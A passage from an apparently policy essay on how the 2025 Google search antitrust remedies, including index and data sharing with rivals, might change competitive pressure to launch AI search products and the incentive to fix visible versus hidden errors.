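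### Antitrust remedies and the pressure to launch

If competition encourages safety shortcuts, a court ruling that makes search more competitive could lead to more of them. In September 2025, Judge Mehta banned Google's exclusive distribution agreements but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for placement (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) set out the detailed terms in December. Google must share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and sell them search results and ads while they build their own systems. It doesn't have to show users a screen for choosing a search engine.

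The remedies cover some AI products as well as ordinary search. In January 2026, the court appointed a technical committee to help supervise them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). Both sides have appealed, and the government is seeking a ban on payments for default placement. As of late October, the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these remedies look risky because sharing data narrows the leader's advantage and brings more teams into the race. In the launch game, their effects are more mixed. Better-equipped rivals could win more business from a slow company, so it has more to lose by waiting. But where people can change search engines easily, launching first is worth less because the company can't hold on to its users. Ending exclusive deals should make changing easier, and choice screens might have helped further.

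Access to Google's index could also make rivals' answers more accurate, since a model that retrieves better pages has fewer gaps to fill with guesses. And a monopoly does not ensure that a company will be careful. Google found in a 2020 study that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue, so its caution with LaMDA depended more on its executives' judgement than on pressure from users.

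Competition penalizes companies for the faults that users notice. Users took screenshots of Bing Chat's odd conversations, and Microsoft changed the product within days. But when a fluent paragraph gives the wrong dose of a medicine and few people open the linked source, the company loses almost nothing unless somebody traces the harm back to it. Faster rivals could therefore push companies to fix embarrassing faults first and leave hidden ones in place.

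Protecting Google from rivals would be a poor solution, because users would lose the benefits of competition and gain only as much caution as Google chose. Legal responsibility for false answers, of the kind the Munich court imposed, would raise the cost of errors for every search company, including the new ones that Google's data helps create.
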